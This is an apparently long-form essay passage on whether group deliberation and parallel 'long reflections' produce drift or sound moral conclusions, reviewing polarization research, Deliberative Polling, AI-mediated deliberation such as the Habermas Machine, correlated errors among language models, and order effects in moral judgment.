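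One explanation is that such a group hears a one-sided pool of arguments. Suppose there are ten arguments for a carbon tax and ten against it, and each of six supporters happens to know three in favor and one against. Before they meet, each supporter knows two more arguments for the tax than against it. After they share everything, they will each know on average about nine in favor (10 × (1 − 0.7^6) ≈ 8.8) and five against (10 × (1 − 0.9^6) ≈ 4.7), a lead of four. If they judge by the size of that lead, they will all become more confident, although nobody has reasoned badly or hidden anything. If six opponents with the opposite knowledge had joined them, the group would have heard on average a little over nine arguments on each side.

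The other standard explanation is social comparison. A woman who thinks of herself as greener than most people joins a group in Boulder and finds that everyone there is just as green. To be greener than they are, she has to take a stronger position. A man with doubts notices that nobody shares them and begins to wonder whether he is wrong. The Colorado participants shifted even in their private answers, so they were not just saying what others wanted to hear. The experiment could not show which explanation mattered more. Because every group was like-minded, it also could not show what mixed groups would have done.

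Some shifts have little to do with which side a group starts on. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) reports on more than 3,000 people who served on over 500 mock juries. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the amount their median member had favored before the discussion. Schkade and colleagues attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" in which arguments for a higher award are more persuasive in a jury room than arguments for a lower one. Such an asymmetry is especially worrying for moral reflection because it pushes every group in the same direction. If harsher punishment or greater self-sacrifice is easier to argue for in a group, a thousand separate groups might all come to favor it and mistake their agreement for evidence that they are right.

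These results count against the proposal that Alice's and Bob's communities deliberate apart. Sunstein (2009), writing about terrorist networks among other cases, warns that members of a separated group can learn to dismiss whatever outsiders think, and that "nothing will disturb the process of polarization" as they then keep talking. The carbon-tax example suggests that polarization stops once a group has shared all its arguments. But people who reflect for centuries will keep inventing arguments, and if they all lean the same way, most of the new ones will probably favor their own side.

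### Deliberative Polling

The political scientist James Fishkin developed Deliberative Polling to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. The organizers survey a random sample of the public, then give them a briefing that sets out the arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee of people with opposing views checks the briefing. The participants then meet, usually for a long weekend, in randomly assigned small groups. Trained moderators make sure each group covers both sides, without giving their own opinions. The groups also agree on questions to put to panels of experts who disagree. At the end, everyone answers the original survey again confidentially.

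The balanced briefing is meant to correct a one-sided pool of arguments. To weaken social comparison, the survey is confidential, nobody votes by a show of hands, and the groups do not have to reach a decision. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without attending.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019 and compared them with a control group of 844 people. Participants discussed 47 proposals in groups of about 13. Democrats and Republicans began far apart on 26 of these, with at least 15 percent of each party at opposite ends of a 0-to-10 scale. By the end, the parties' average positions had moved closer on 22 of the 26. Compared with the control group, the parties ended up significantly closer, or on the same side,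 on 20 proposals.

People who started at 0 or 10 moved toward each other on all 26 proposals. Someone at the end of a scale can only stay there or move inward, so chance alone would produce some of this movement, but the movement was significantly larger than in the control group on every proposal.

The parties sometimes moved closer by shifting in the same direction rather than meeting in the middle. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, while Democratic opposition rose from 58 to 75 percent. Both parties became more welcoming, and the gap shrank because Republicans moved further. On the economy, the shift often came from Democrats. Their support for a government savings bond for every newborn child fell from 62 to 21 percent, and Republican support, already low, fell too. Feelings toward the other party also warmed. On a scale from 0 to 100, each party's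 members rated the other party at about 20 before the weekend and about 33 to 35 after it, which is still low. The control group's ratings barely changed.

Most of this wore off. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up survey of both groups in July 2020, ten months later. On immigration, participants had moved 1.17 points in a liberal direction over the weekend, but only 0.34 points remained. Across all the issues together, the weekend had no lasting effect relative to the control group. The warmer feelings toward the other party had also largely faded.

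Political engagement seemed to last. Participants followed the 2020 campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their opinions worth listening to. In October 2020, they favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, while the control group favored him by 4. The weekend doesn't account for the whole difference, because the participants were more liberal and better educated than the control group from the start. Fishkin and colleagues adjusted for such differences and estimated that the changes in policy views during the weekend raised the chance of a Biden vote by about two percentage points.

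### Citizens' assemblies and the Habermas Machine

A citizens' assembly also brings together randomly selected people, but it has to agree on a recommendation. In 2004, about 160 residents of British Columbia met over many weekends to consider how the province should elect its legislature, and they recommended a new voting system. In a referendum the next year, almost 58 percent of voters supported it, just short of the 60 percent it needed. This is mildly reassuring about drift, because the small group's conclusion appealed to most voters. But voters may have trusted the assembly without following its reasoning, and nobody knows whether a second assembly would have recommended the same system.

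Researchers measured opinions more closely in an online assembly that used an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. The machine is now dated, since it ran on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, but researchers still compare later work with it.

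Each member of a group, usually of five people, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses those predictions to run a simulated election and shows the group the winning drafts. Members rank these drafts and write criticisms of the favorite. The system then produces revised statements, which the members also rank. A round takes about 15 minutes.

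Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, although the mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a promised bonus. After deliberation, agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. Groups that only read one another's opinions showed no such change. Tessler and colleagues found a similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from mediation in general rather than from AI.

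People in the minority made up 29 percent of their groups on average, but the machine gave their opinions a weight of 36 percent in the revised statements. Even so, people's own views were more likely to move toward the majority than away from it. This hardly matters in an hour-long experiment, but over hundreds of rounds dissent might slowly disappear even with a fair mediator.

For the online assembly, 200 people representative of the British population met for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023, without hearing expert testimony. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five there was some evidence that opinion moved the same way across groups. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 percent. Opinions on Brexit did not move. The researchers checked whether a slant in the machine's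 statements explained the shifts and found no evidence that it did. There could still have been a rhetorical asymmetry like the one in the mock juries, because some of the participants' own arguments may have sounded better in a group.

Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, suggest that people may have trusted it because it seemed objective, without understanding the choices its designers had made. For example, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that an earlier version tried several ways to combine preferences, including one that counted everyone equally and another that considered only the person who disliked a statement most. This hidden setting could change which "common ground" statement the same five people received.

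### Newer studies of AI in group discussion

Other researchers have since tried AI in different roles, with mixed results. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) used it to prepare people for a discussion. They randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities. Some talked with an AI that asked about their reasons and how an opponent might think, but offered no opinion. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Participants then discussed a policy in groups of three.

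Groups that had talked with the AI had better discussions, with about 62 percent of them scoring above the median group from the video condition. Writing alone brought no detectable improvement. It also left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did, though the difference was only just statistically significant. If the difference is real, it is a warning for Hugh, whose copies spend their hour alone. The AI did not seem to push people toward any particular position. Those who used it changed their minds earlier, before they met their group, but by the end people in all three conditions had changed their views by about the same amount.

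"Better" here means that a language model scored the discussion higher on qualities such as justification, respect and effort to find consensus. The questions had come from the same model, so its scores may have been higher for people who had picked up its way of talking. Li and colleagues compared its scores with another model's and with human checks of 108 messages, and found them reliable. But the checks may not have caught a shared preference for a certain style.

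An AI that joins the conversation may help less. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) covers two studies in which 879 people, in groups of three, divided real money among charities. One compared three leading AI models as facilitators, and the other compared several styles of facilitation with no facilitator. The abstract reports no significant improvement in either study. These results show that adding a capable AI to a group is not enough to ensure improvement, but they are not a failed replication of the Habermas Machine, which worked from private opinions and never took part in a live discussion.

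People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. They were judging the idea without having seen what the AI could do. But if skeptics stay away from an AI-assisted reflection, its participants will agree more before any argument begins.

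People can also sort themselves into like-minded groups once a discussion begins. In an experiment reported in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), participants talked in groups for three minutes at a time and could then stay, switch to another group or start a new one. As the title indicates, AI suggestions for their messages could reduce their tendency to gather with people who agreed with them. A long reflection would give participants many more chances to choose whom they talk with.

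### Which safeguards the evidence supports

The Colorado groups polarized and the Dallas groups mostly did the opposite. Mixing people with different views probably explains some of the difference, but the Dallas groups also had briefings, moderators, experts and a whole weekend together. Every participant got all of this along with the mixed groups, so America in One Room is good evidence that the combination reduces polarization, but weak evidence that any single part does.

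Li and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of mixed membership, because the benefit of their AI was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed. But they did not assign disagreement at random. Most of the one-sided groups were discussing public broadcasting, because few people in the sample wanted to end its federal funding. The topic might therefore explain the difference as well as the membership.

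The evidence for discussion itself is stronger. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier Deliberative Polls in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. The best-supported feature is the chance to criticize a draft. Tessler and colleagues had people write criticisms and then showed them statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the criticisms. People preferred the statements from that version. This shows that criticism produces statements people like more, which is useful in a negotiation, but it does not show that the statements are wiser.

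Confidential surveys prevent people from copying one another's final answers, but the Colorado participants' private answers still polarized, so confidentiality alone is not enough. None of these studies varied the balance of the briefing or the neutrality of the moderator while holding everything else constant.

Random selection also has limits, because organizers can choose whom to invite but not who accepts. At a weekend of political discussion in Dallas, the share of people with no more than a high-school education was 11 percentage points lower among participants than in the control group. A reflection that lasted for decades would put off many more people than a weekend does, and those who stayed might share an unusual taste for abstract argument.

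Organizers have more power over the content than over who attends, because they choose the proposals, the experts and the people who check the briefing. More than 90 percent of the Dallas participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. But participants can notice a pushy moderator more easily than the omission of an argument they have never heard. The shifts went left on immigration and right on the economy, which counts against a simple partisan slant, though not against subtler ones. Organizers could test for these by having two rival committees write separate briefings, giving each to half of the groups at random, and comparing the groups' conclusions to see whether they depended on the briefing.

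### Whether agreement means better judgment

Suppose that in 1900 half of a group wants votes for women and the other half is opposed. After a weekend of friendly discussion, they all agree to give the vote to women who own property. They are less polarized, but half of them have moved away from what most people now consider the right answer. Like-minded suffragists who met on their own and grew more radical would have ended up closer to it. Whether polarization rises or falls is therefore a poor measure of moral error.

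*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection by Volpe, who reads Habermas as treating consensus as a precondition for good discussion and not as its purpose. On that reading, a machine that searches for whatever statement people will endorse could work against deliberation. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement they still have. For a long reflection, such a statement would often be better than agreement, because later participants could reopen the disagreements it records.

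There is some evidence of better thinking. The Dallas participants learned relevant facts, and ten months later they knew more about general politics, such as which party controlled each house of Congress. Knowing more should help people judge whether a policy will work, but it helps less when they disagree about what the policy should achieve.

### From a weekend to many generations

Fading effects disappoint people who hope that deliberation will improve democracy, but they also provide some protection against drift. The Dallas participants went home to their old friends and news sources, which pulled them back toward their earlier views. People in a permanent reflection may have no outside life to return to that would do the same.

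The immigration figures show how much this could matter. Participants moved 1.17 points over the weekend and kept about 29 percent of the change. If they met every ten months, and each meeting moved them by the same amount with the same rate of fading afterward, the total shift would level off at about 1.65 points (1.17 ÷ (1 − 0.29)). If nothing faded, they would reach the end of the scale by the fourth weekend. Neither is a forecast, since people would probably learn less at each meeting. A study of one weekend cannot show which is closer to what would happen over a century.

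The experiments also kept the questions fixed, which made change measurable. Over a longer period, the questions change too. Tessler and colleagues describe a 20-year public consultation on how the United States should allocate donated kidneys. The existing system considered time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient stood to gain. People objected that this might discriminate against the elderly and overlook urgent cases, and the final formula weighed ten factors. A survey in the first year would have missed much of what the participants came to care about.

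The group's membership will also change, so its values can drift even if no individual's do. Suppose half the members of a reflection doubt its main conclusion, and 5 percent of the doubters leave every decade while all the believers stay. After a century, doubters will make up about 37 percent of the group, although nobody has changed their mind. Births, deaths and recruitment could have similar effects. A weekend deliberation is too short to show any of these effects.

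Digital minds would not have some human limits, such as fatigue. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that however fast an AI mediator works, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It explores having AI representatives deliberate instead. They could talk for the equivalent of centuries, but experiments on people in a Dallas hotel provide little evidence about whether such representatives would polarize.

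Being swayed by one-sided arguments and wanting to compare well with others are ordinary human traits, so they will probably persist as long as the participants are recognizably human. There is less reason to expect moderators and balanced briefings to keep working for generations, because the people running them would be drifting too. The Dallas organizers could tell what effect their weekend had by comparing participants with 844 people who did not attend. A single reflection that included all of humanity would have no comparison group.

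## Running many reflections in parallel from different starting points

Instead of relying on a single reflection, organizers could start many, each with its own participants, starting point and history. One might begin with Kenyan Quakers who decide by consensus, and another with secular philosophers in Seoul who vote. The organizers would keep the runs apart so that a trap or a demagogue in one could not affect the others. After perhaps a thousand years, they would compare or combine the conclusions.

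### What variety adds

The organizers could also start a hundred exact copies of the Quaker community. If the copies reached a hundred different conclusions, that would show how much the outcome depends on luck. But like Hugh's copies, they would all have the same flaws, such as a misplaced faith in consensus.

Copies of an AI model tend to end up alike. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of copies discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. The conversations began similarly across models, but each model's copies then moved toward their own style, and did so again when the researchers repeated some of the conversations. When two different models talked, Claude Haiku strongly shifted its partners toward its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. This is a further reason to keep runs apart, since contact could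 erase the variety that the organizers chose.

The organizers could vary methods as well as people. Suppose they pair each of ten cultures with each of ten methods, such as short sessions or implants. If all ten runs with implants end in fanaticism, whatever the culture, the implants are the likely cause.

Carlsmith also imagines a larger version of his freely roaming "ghost" that may look similar to a set of separate runs. The ghost copies itself, invites other people in and builds a whole civilization, which eventually reports what it values. When one copy tries a risky idea, many others watch in case it goes wrong. Separate runs lose this protection because people in one run can't rescue those in another. But the ghosts all talk to one another and descend from one man, so an idea that any copy of Carlsmith would fall for might take over the entire civilization. Carlsmith wonders how far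 such civilizations would diverge if they started out almost identical, and only separate runs could show him.

Variety can also lower quality. A run founded by sadists would add useful variety, but its conclusions would probably be poor. But if the organizers choose only kind, thoughtful professors, the runs may all have the same blind spots. Even very different human communities share some flaws. For example, societies in both the Americas and Eurasia practiced slavery, although their peoples had almost no contact for more than ten thousand years.

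### How a shared flaw changes the odds

Suppose 100 reflections run in parallel, and each has a 90 percent chance of ending in a trap. If they fail independently, the chance that all of them end in a trap is 0.9^100, or about 0.003 percent, and on average ten will escape.

Now suppose that every run relies on the same AI adviser, which has a 20 percent chance of containing a flaw that ruins them all. With n runs, the chance of total failure is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9^n. It is 48 percent for ten runs and 20.4 percent for 50, and it stays above 20 percent no matter how many runs the organizers add. If they instead divide the 100 runs into four groups, each with a different adviser that independently has a 20 percent chance of a ruinous flaw, the chance of total failure falls to about 0.4 percent.

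Comparing runs two at a time can miss a shared flaw. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) applies the same kind of formula to groups of AI models, and shows that correlations between pairs are not enough to determine how often the whole group will fail. For example, suppose two runs each fail or succeed on the toss of a coin, and a third fails exactly when the first two have the same result. Any two of the three look independent, but all three fail together a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth for three independent runs.

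In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published the best-known argument for trusting a group of independent judges, now called the jury theorem. If each judge has a better than even chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With 101 judges who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. The result depends on independence. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that something leads all the judges to the wrong answer, and that otherwise each is right 75 percent of the time. Each judge is still right 60 percent of the time overall, but the majority is right at most 80 percent of the time, however large the group.

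The theorem also implies that if each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. A hundred independent runs that each have a 10 percent chance of ending well will almost certainly include at least one good result, but if the runs that end badly agree on some question, their answer will almost certainly win a majority vote.

### Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

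AI systems may do much of the reflecting, or advise the people who do. Using models from different companies may not make the runs independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found considerable overlap in the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

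Newer models show a similar pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge which of two AI responses is better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The correlation between a leading model and one that anyone can download was only 0.07. Organizers might therefore gain more independence by including some weaker models than by adding another leading one, although the weaker models could make a vote less accurate.

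Even a moderate correlation between estimates can cancel most of the benefit of averaging many of them. If every pair among n estimates has correlation r, their average is worth only n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between small models' guesses at unknown quantities. At that correlation, 30 estimates count as about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above 1.7. *Hidden Clones* (2026) similarly reports that 17 models that answer questions about images together counted as fewer than three independent voters.

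Chen gave 67 models from 21 companies 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 5.2 percent of problems, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. In a set of 79 multiple-choice science questions, almost every question was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen removed the answer options, all the models failed on the same ten questions. Moral questions rarely come with a list of options, so shared failures may be common there too.

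Some models make largely unrelated errors. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), eight models had very similar errors across 62 questions, with a mean correlation of 0.90, but Claude's and Gemini's errors were almost unrelated (0.12). Organizers would have to measure this correlation for the models they planned to use, preferably on moral questions.

The evidence on moral questions is mixed. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave five American and five Chinese models 3,000 dilemmas based on Reddit posts. Each possible action expressed one of ten values, such as security or benevolence. The models had nearly identical overall preferences among the values, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00, while correlations between pairs of human participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because each person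 answered only about 107 questions and chance therefore affected their results more. Two models could also have the same overall preferences while disagreeing about many particular dilemmas.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found instead that models differ in the moral concerns they rely on, and that these differences grow with capability. Both findings could be right, since Huang and colleagues also found less agreement on a questionnaire about values than on dilemmas. Models may still leave out much of what people care about. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, 2025) found that, on 1,618 real dilemmas, models drew on a narrower set of values than people did and matched human judgments well only where most people agreed.

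Long conversations come closer to reflection than single answers do. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) let pairs of copies of seven models talk for 60 messages without a set task. Four of the models drifted into the same "spiritual bliss" state, full of meditative and symbolic language. The researchers also surveyed six models with and without these conversations, which on average moved the models' answers toward moral relativism and the view that nature is conscious. The models in Ko and Geiping's experiments stayed further apart, perhaps because they had a topic to discuss. But runs led by the four models that drifted could fail in the same way, even though each model came from a different company.

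Better instructions could help AI runs start in different places, but nobody knows whether the runs would stay different over a long reflection. An earlier paper claimed that when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, their answers fell into just two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers, but the models also made many rarer comparisons, including to a pickpocket and a glacier. Changing the prompt made the answers more varied.

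Human founders would probably bring more variety, but they could lose it if every community consulted the same few models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this effect among people who forecast world events online. Three older models made very similar errors on 568 forecasting questions, with a mean correlation of 0.77. After ChatGPT's launch, the human forecasts moved toward the models' predictions, but the forecasters' improving accuracy could explain the whole shift. This is weak reassurance, because the test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The forecasters were also unusually skilled, and they could eventually check their forecasts against events, whereas a community reflecting on ethics would have no such check.

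### Voting, a moral parliament or separate shares

A vote among the runs can reject a good answer that one of them found. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but the majority was right for only 84.3 percent. The best single model scored 90.5 percent. The researchers could identify that model because they had an answer key. Nobody has an answer key for ethics, and people in a trapped run will be as sure of their conclusions as people in a good one.

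In Chen's results, three different models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. When accuracy varied widely, though, the weaker models often outvoted the best one. Voting among runs also has political problems. Anyone who could start extra runs would gain extra votes, and a majority that barely cared about something could ban it even if a minority valued it highly.

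A moral parliament would give minorities more influence. Bostrom and Ord developed the idea for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right, and the delegates bargain and vote. They bargain as if each option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. This gives a large group a reason to compromise with small ones.

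Each of 100 runs could send one delegate to a parliament. Suppose the ten delegates from the good runs care enormously about protecting digital minds from torture, while the others hardly care. The ten could offer their votes on everything else in return for that protection. But they would have to bargain with the other 90, who come from trapped runs and whose arguments might convert them. Carlsmith adds that somebody must choose the parliament's rules, which already involves judgments about value.

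The organizers could avoid collective decisions by giving each run control of an equal share of the universe. They would not have to recognize the good runs or persuade anyone. If ten runs in a hundred end well, at least a tenth of the resources would go toward good values. That could be nearly enough for people who want a few happy planets, but those who value every galaxy equally would lose 90 percent of what was possible. A run could also use its share to create suffering, so the organizers would need to limit what each run may do.

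### How trade could rescue a minority

In MacAskill's illustration, 10 percent of the runs end with good values and 90 percent end in traps, but moral trade between them lets the good values be 90 percent satisfied across the whole universe. In moral trade, people with different values make exchanges that each side thinks improve the world.

Suppose there are 100,000 galaxies, and each of the 100 runs receives ten nearby ones and 990 distant ones. People in the 90 trapped runs want only to build shrines they can visit, so they have no use for distant galaxies. People in the ten good runs value all galaxies equally. They offer each trapped run one more nearby galaxy in return for 890 distant ones. If everyone accepts, each trapped run will have 11 nearby galaxies instead of ten, and the good runs will hold 90,010 of the 100,000 galaxies.

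Two groups can also share the same resources. Forethought gives the example of one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. If they create beings who are both blissful and wise, each group may get almost everything it wants.

The bargain over galaxies fails if people in the trapped runs want to fill every galaxy with shrines, because they would value the 890th galaxy as much as the first, and people in the good runs would have little to offer them. Forethought expects such values to become more common as people grow richer and satisfy their other wants. A creed that spreads well enough to trap people may also include a command to expand without limit. Similar values do not necessarily make trade easier. Two groups that each want the universe to worship a different god may have less to exchange with each other than either has with a group that mainly wants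 to protect nature.

Trade also requires secure property and enforceable promises, or the 90 trapped runs could take what the good runs own. Forethought thinks superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable and find many more worthwhile trades. The organizers would have to set up these protections and assign each run's share before anyone knew which runs would end well. They could also let AI negotiators discuss only galaxies and prices, so that nobody had to hear arguments for a trapped run's views.

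Threats could turn trade into a disaster. If people in one run care deeply about animals, those in another could demand more galaxies by threatening to torture billions of animals. Good people are probably less willing to make such threats, so they would tend to be the victims, and could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat. If someone did carry one out, the harm could outweigh everything else. Suppose a galaxy full of suffering is 100 times as bad as a galaxy full of happiness is good. Using 1 percent of the galaxies to carry out threats would then more than cancel the good in the other 99 percent.

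A common rule could make any agreement reached under threat unenforceable. But a threat can look like hard bargaining. Someone who says they will raise animals in misery unless you pay them may have planned to raise them that way anyway, in which case paying them not to is an ordinary moral trade. A court would have to determine what they would have done if you had not existed. Forethought admits it has not studied threats closely, and it doubts that everyone would accept a legal system able to prevent them, or that such a system would last.

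### Hostile runs and the people in failed ones

Adding runs raises the chance of at least one good result, but also the chance of at least one dangerous one. Suppose that each run independently has a 10 percent chance of ending well and a 1 percent chance of becoming hostile enough to attack the others. With 44 runs, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one ends well and a 36 percent chance that at least one turns hostile. With 100 runs, the risk of hostility rises to 63 percent. The organizers could keep weapons out of the runs and postpone handing over any galaxies, but this would give them enormous power over everyone else.

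The people in failed runs matter too. If each of 90 trapped runs contains a million conscious people for a thousand years, they will live a total of 90 billion years, or about 11 years for everyone now alive. A trap need not make its followers miserable, but one that glorified pain might. Carlsmith's thought experiment avoids this problem by assuming that nothing his ghost does has moral significance, but organizers of real runs could not assume that.

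Shutting down a run that had become cruel might kill its inhabitants, so it would be better to enforce a few basic rights from the start, such as freedom from torture and the right to leave. People who left a trapped run might bring the trap with them, so they would need somewhere comfortable to live apart from the other runs. Since every run would have the same rights and enforcers, a flaw in either could affect them all.

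Smaller runs would reduce the harm. If each run had a thousand people instead of a million, a thousandth as many people would live in failed runs, but smaller runs might also produce fewer new ideas. Consent is harder to arrange, because even if the founders agreed to the risk, their children could not. The organizers would also have to decide before they began whether it is wrong to create people who will probably grow up in a trapped society, which is one of the questions the runs are supposed to answer.

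## Testing whether reflections converge

Nobody can look up the right answers to moral questions, so agreement between separate reflections is one of the few signs of success the organizers will have. If Quakers in Kenya and philosophers in Seoul hold the same view of insect suffering after a thousand years apart, the organizers will be tempted to believe that view. How strongly the agreement supports it depends on how the two reflections differed and how likely they were to agree even if something had gone wrong.

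### Four ways to compare answers

The simplest test is to ask one run the same question again later. If Seoul's answer changes every decade and nobody can point to a new argument, its latest answer deserves little trust. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to rate six dilemmas in which someone could cause one death to save five, then to rate them again about a week later with only the characters' names changed. On average, 49 percent of the ratings changed, and 14 percent crossed from one side of the scale to the other. Few of these changes seem to have come from reflection. In a third round, people who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again, and those who said that thought or discussion had changed their minds accounted for only about a sixth of the changes.

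A group's total can hide this instability. If 14 of every 100 members switch sides each week, seven in each direction, the total stays the same, so the organizers should track individuals as well as totals. Stable answers can rule out noise and drift, but they can't rule out a trap, because a run of reflection stuck in one would give the same answer forever.

Another test compares runs whose founders held different values, such as one started by Quakers and one by philosophers. If both groups reach the same conclusion, it probably doesn't depend on what either believed at first. If they disagree, the cause could be their founding values or chance, and the organizers would need several runs from each starting point to tell which.

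The organizers could also keep the people the same and change the order in which they hear the arguments. With digital minds, they could give exact copies different orders. Ten arguments have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the organizers would have to test a sample. If 5 percent of orders led to a different conclusion, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^60). Disagreement caused by the order is harder to justify than disagreement between founders, because hardly anyone thinks the right answer depends on which argument a person heard first.

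The remaining test varies the method of reflection. One run might begin with general principles, another with particular cases, and a third might have delegates bargain. The method can matter even for simple questions. People who judge two acts separately sometimes rank them in the opposite order from people who compare them side by side. But somebody has to decide which methods to include, because the organizers would learn nothing if a run that settled every question by coin toss disagreed with the others.

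A stopping rule could combine all four tests. The organizers might close a question once the answer has lasted a century, nine in ten runs share it regardless of founders or method, and fewer than one in twenty orders of argument change it. But each additional check would give them another chance to stop by accident. Suppose unsound runs change their answers at random and happen to agree at 5 percent of checks. If the organizers check every decade for two centuries and stop at the first agreement, they have a 64 percent chance of stopping by accident (1 − 0.95^20). Requiring agreement at three checks in a row would cut this to about 0.2 percent, provided the checks are independent. Real drift is slow, so they would have to space the checks far enough apart for a chance agreement to end before the next one.

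### How the order of cases changes moral judgments

Psychologists have studied the effect of order mostly with the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. Most people judge Push more harshly, but their judgment of Switch depends on which case they read first.

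Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) that professional philosophers are about as susceptible to order effects as anyone else. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they looked for conditions under which expertise would reduce these effects. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Across both groups, 24 percent gave Push and Switch the same rating when they read Switch first, compared with 45 percent when they read Push first. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, the figures were 26 and 56 percent, although these figures include responses to a variant in which a trapdoor replaces the push. The specialists' shift was larger than other philosophers', but the difference could be due to chance.

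Half the participants received instructions to reflect and to imagine other versions of each case. They had to wait 15 seconds before answering and took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem were no less affected by it.

Wording had an even larger effect. In one problem, participants could save 200 of 800 people for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. In problems of this kind, 32 percent of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of lives saved, and 79 percent did when the same options were described in terms of deaths. The gap was smaller among people who had just seen a similar problem in the opposite wording. This is encouraging for longer reflection, since hearing a question put both ways may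 remove some of the bias.

These shifts would be more serious if they also changed people's principles, because principles guide later judgments. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62 percent of philosophers endorsed it after reading the cases in one order and 46 percent after reading them in another. The later study did not reproduce this difference (59 and 62 percent), but only 66 of its philosophers were in conditions close to the original, too few for a fair comparison.

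Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested ethicists and laypeople for five biases, most of them related to wording. Overall, the biases affected both groups. The effect was smaller for ethicists, but the difference could be due to chance. In one dilemma, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark only by luring it into the path of a fisherman. Whether the question mentioned the swimmers' rescue or the fisherman's death significantly affected laypeople's answers but not ethicists'. Expertise may therefore help with some biases, but Horvath and Wiegmann doubt that anyone could tell which ones without testing them.

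The order in which cases reach court can have a permanent effect on the law, because later courts follow earlier decisions. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, asked laypeople to imagine they were judges. A hospital patient wanted to end his life there so that his organs could save two others. When the patient had multiple sclerosis and his case came first, 61 of 98 participants granted the request. When it came after an otherwise identical request from a patient with depression, only 39 of 101 did. Most participants refused the patient with depression in either order. A long reflection that built each conclusion on the last would be vulnerable to the same lasting effects of order.

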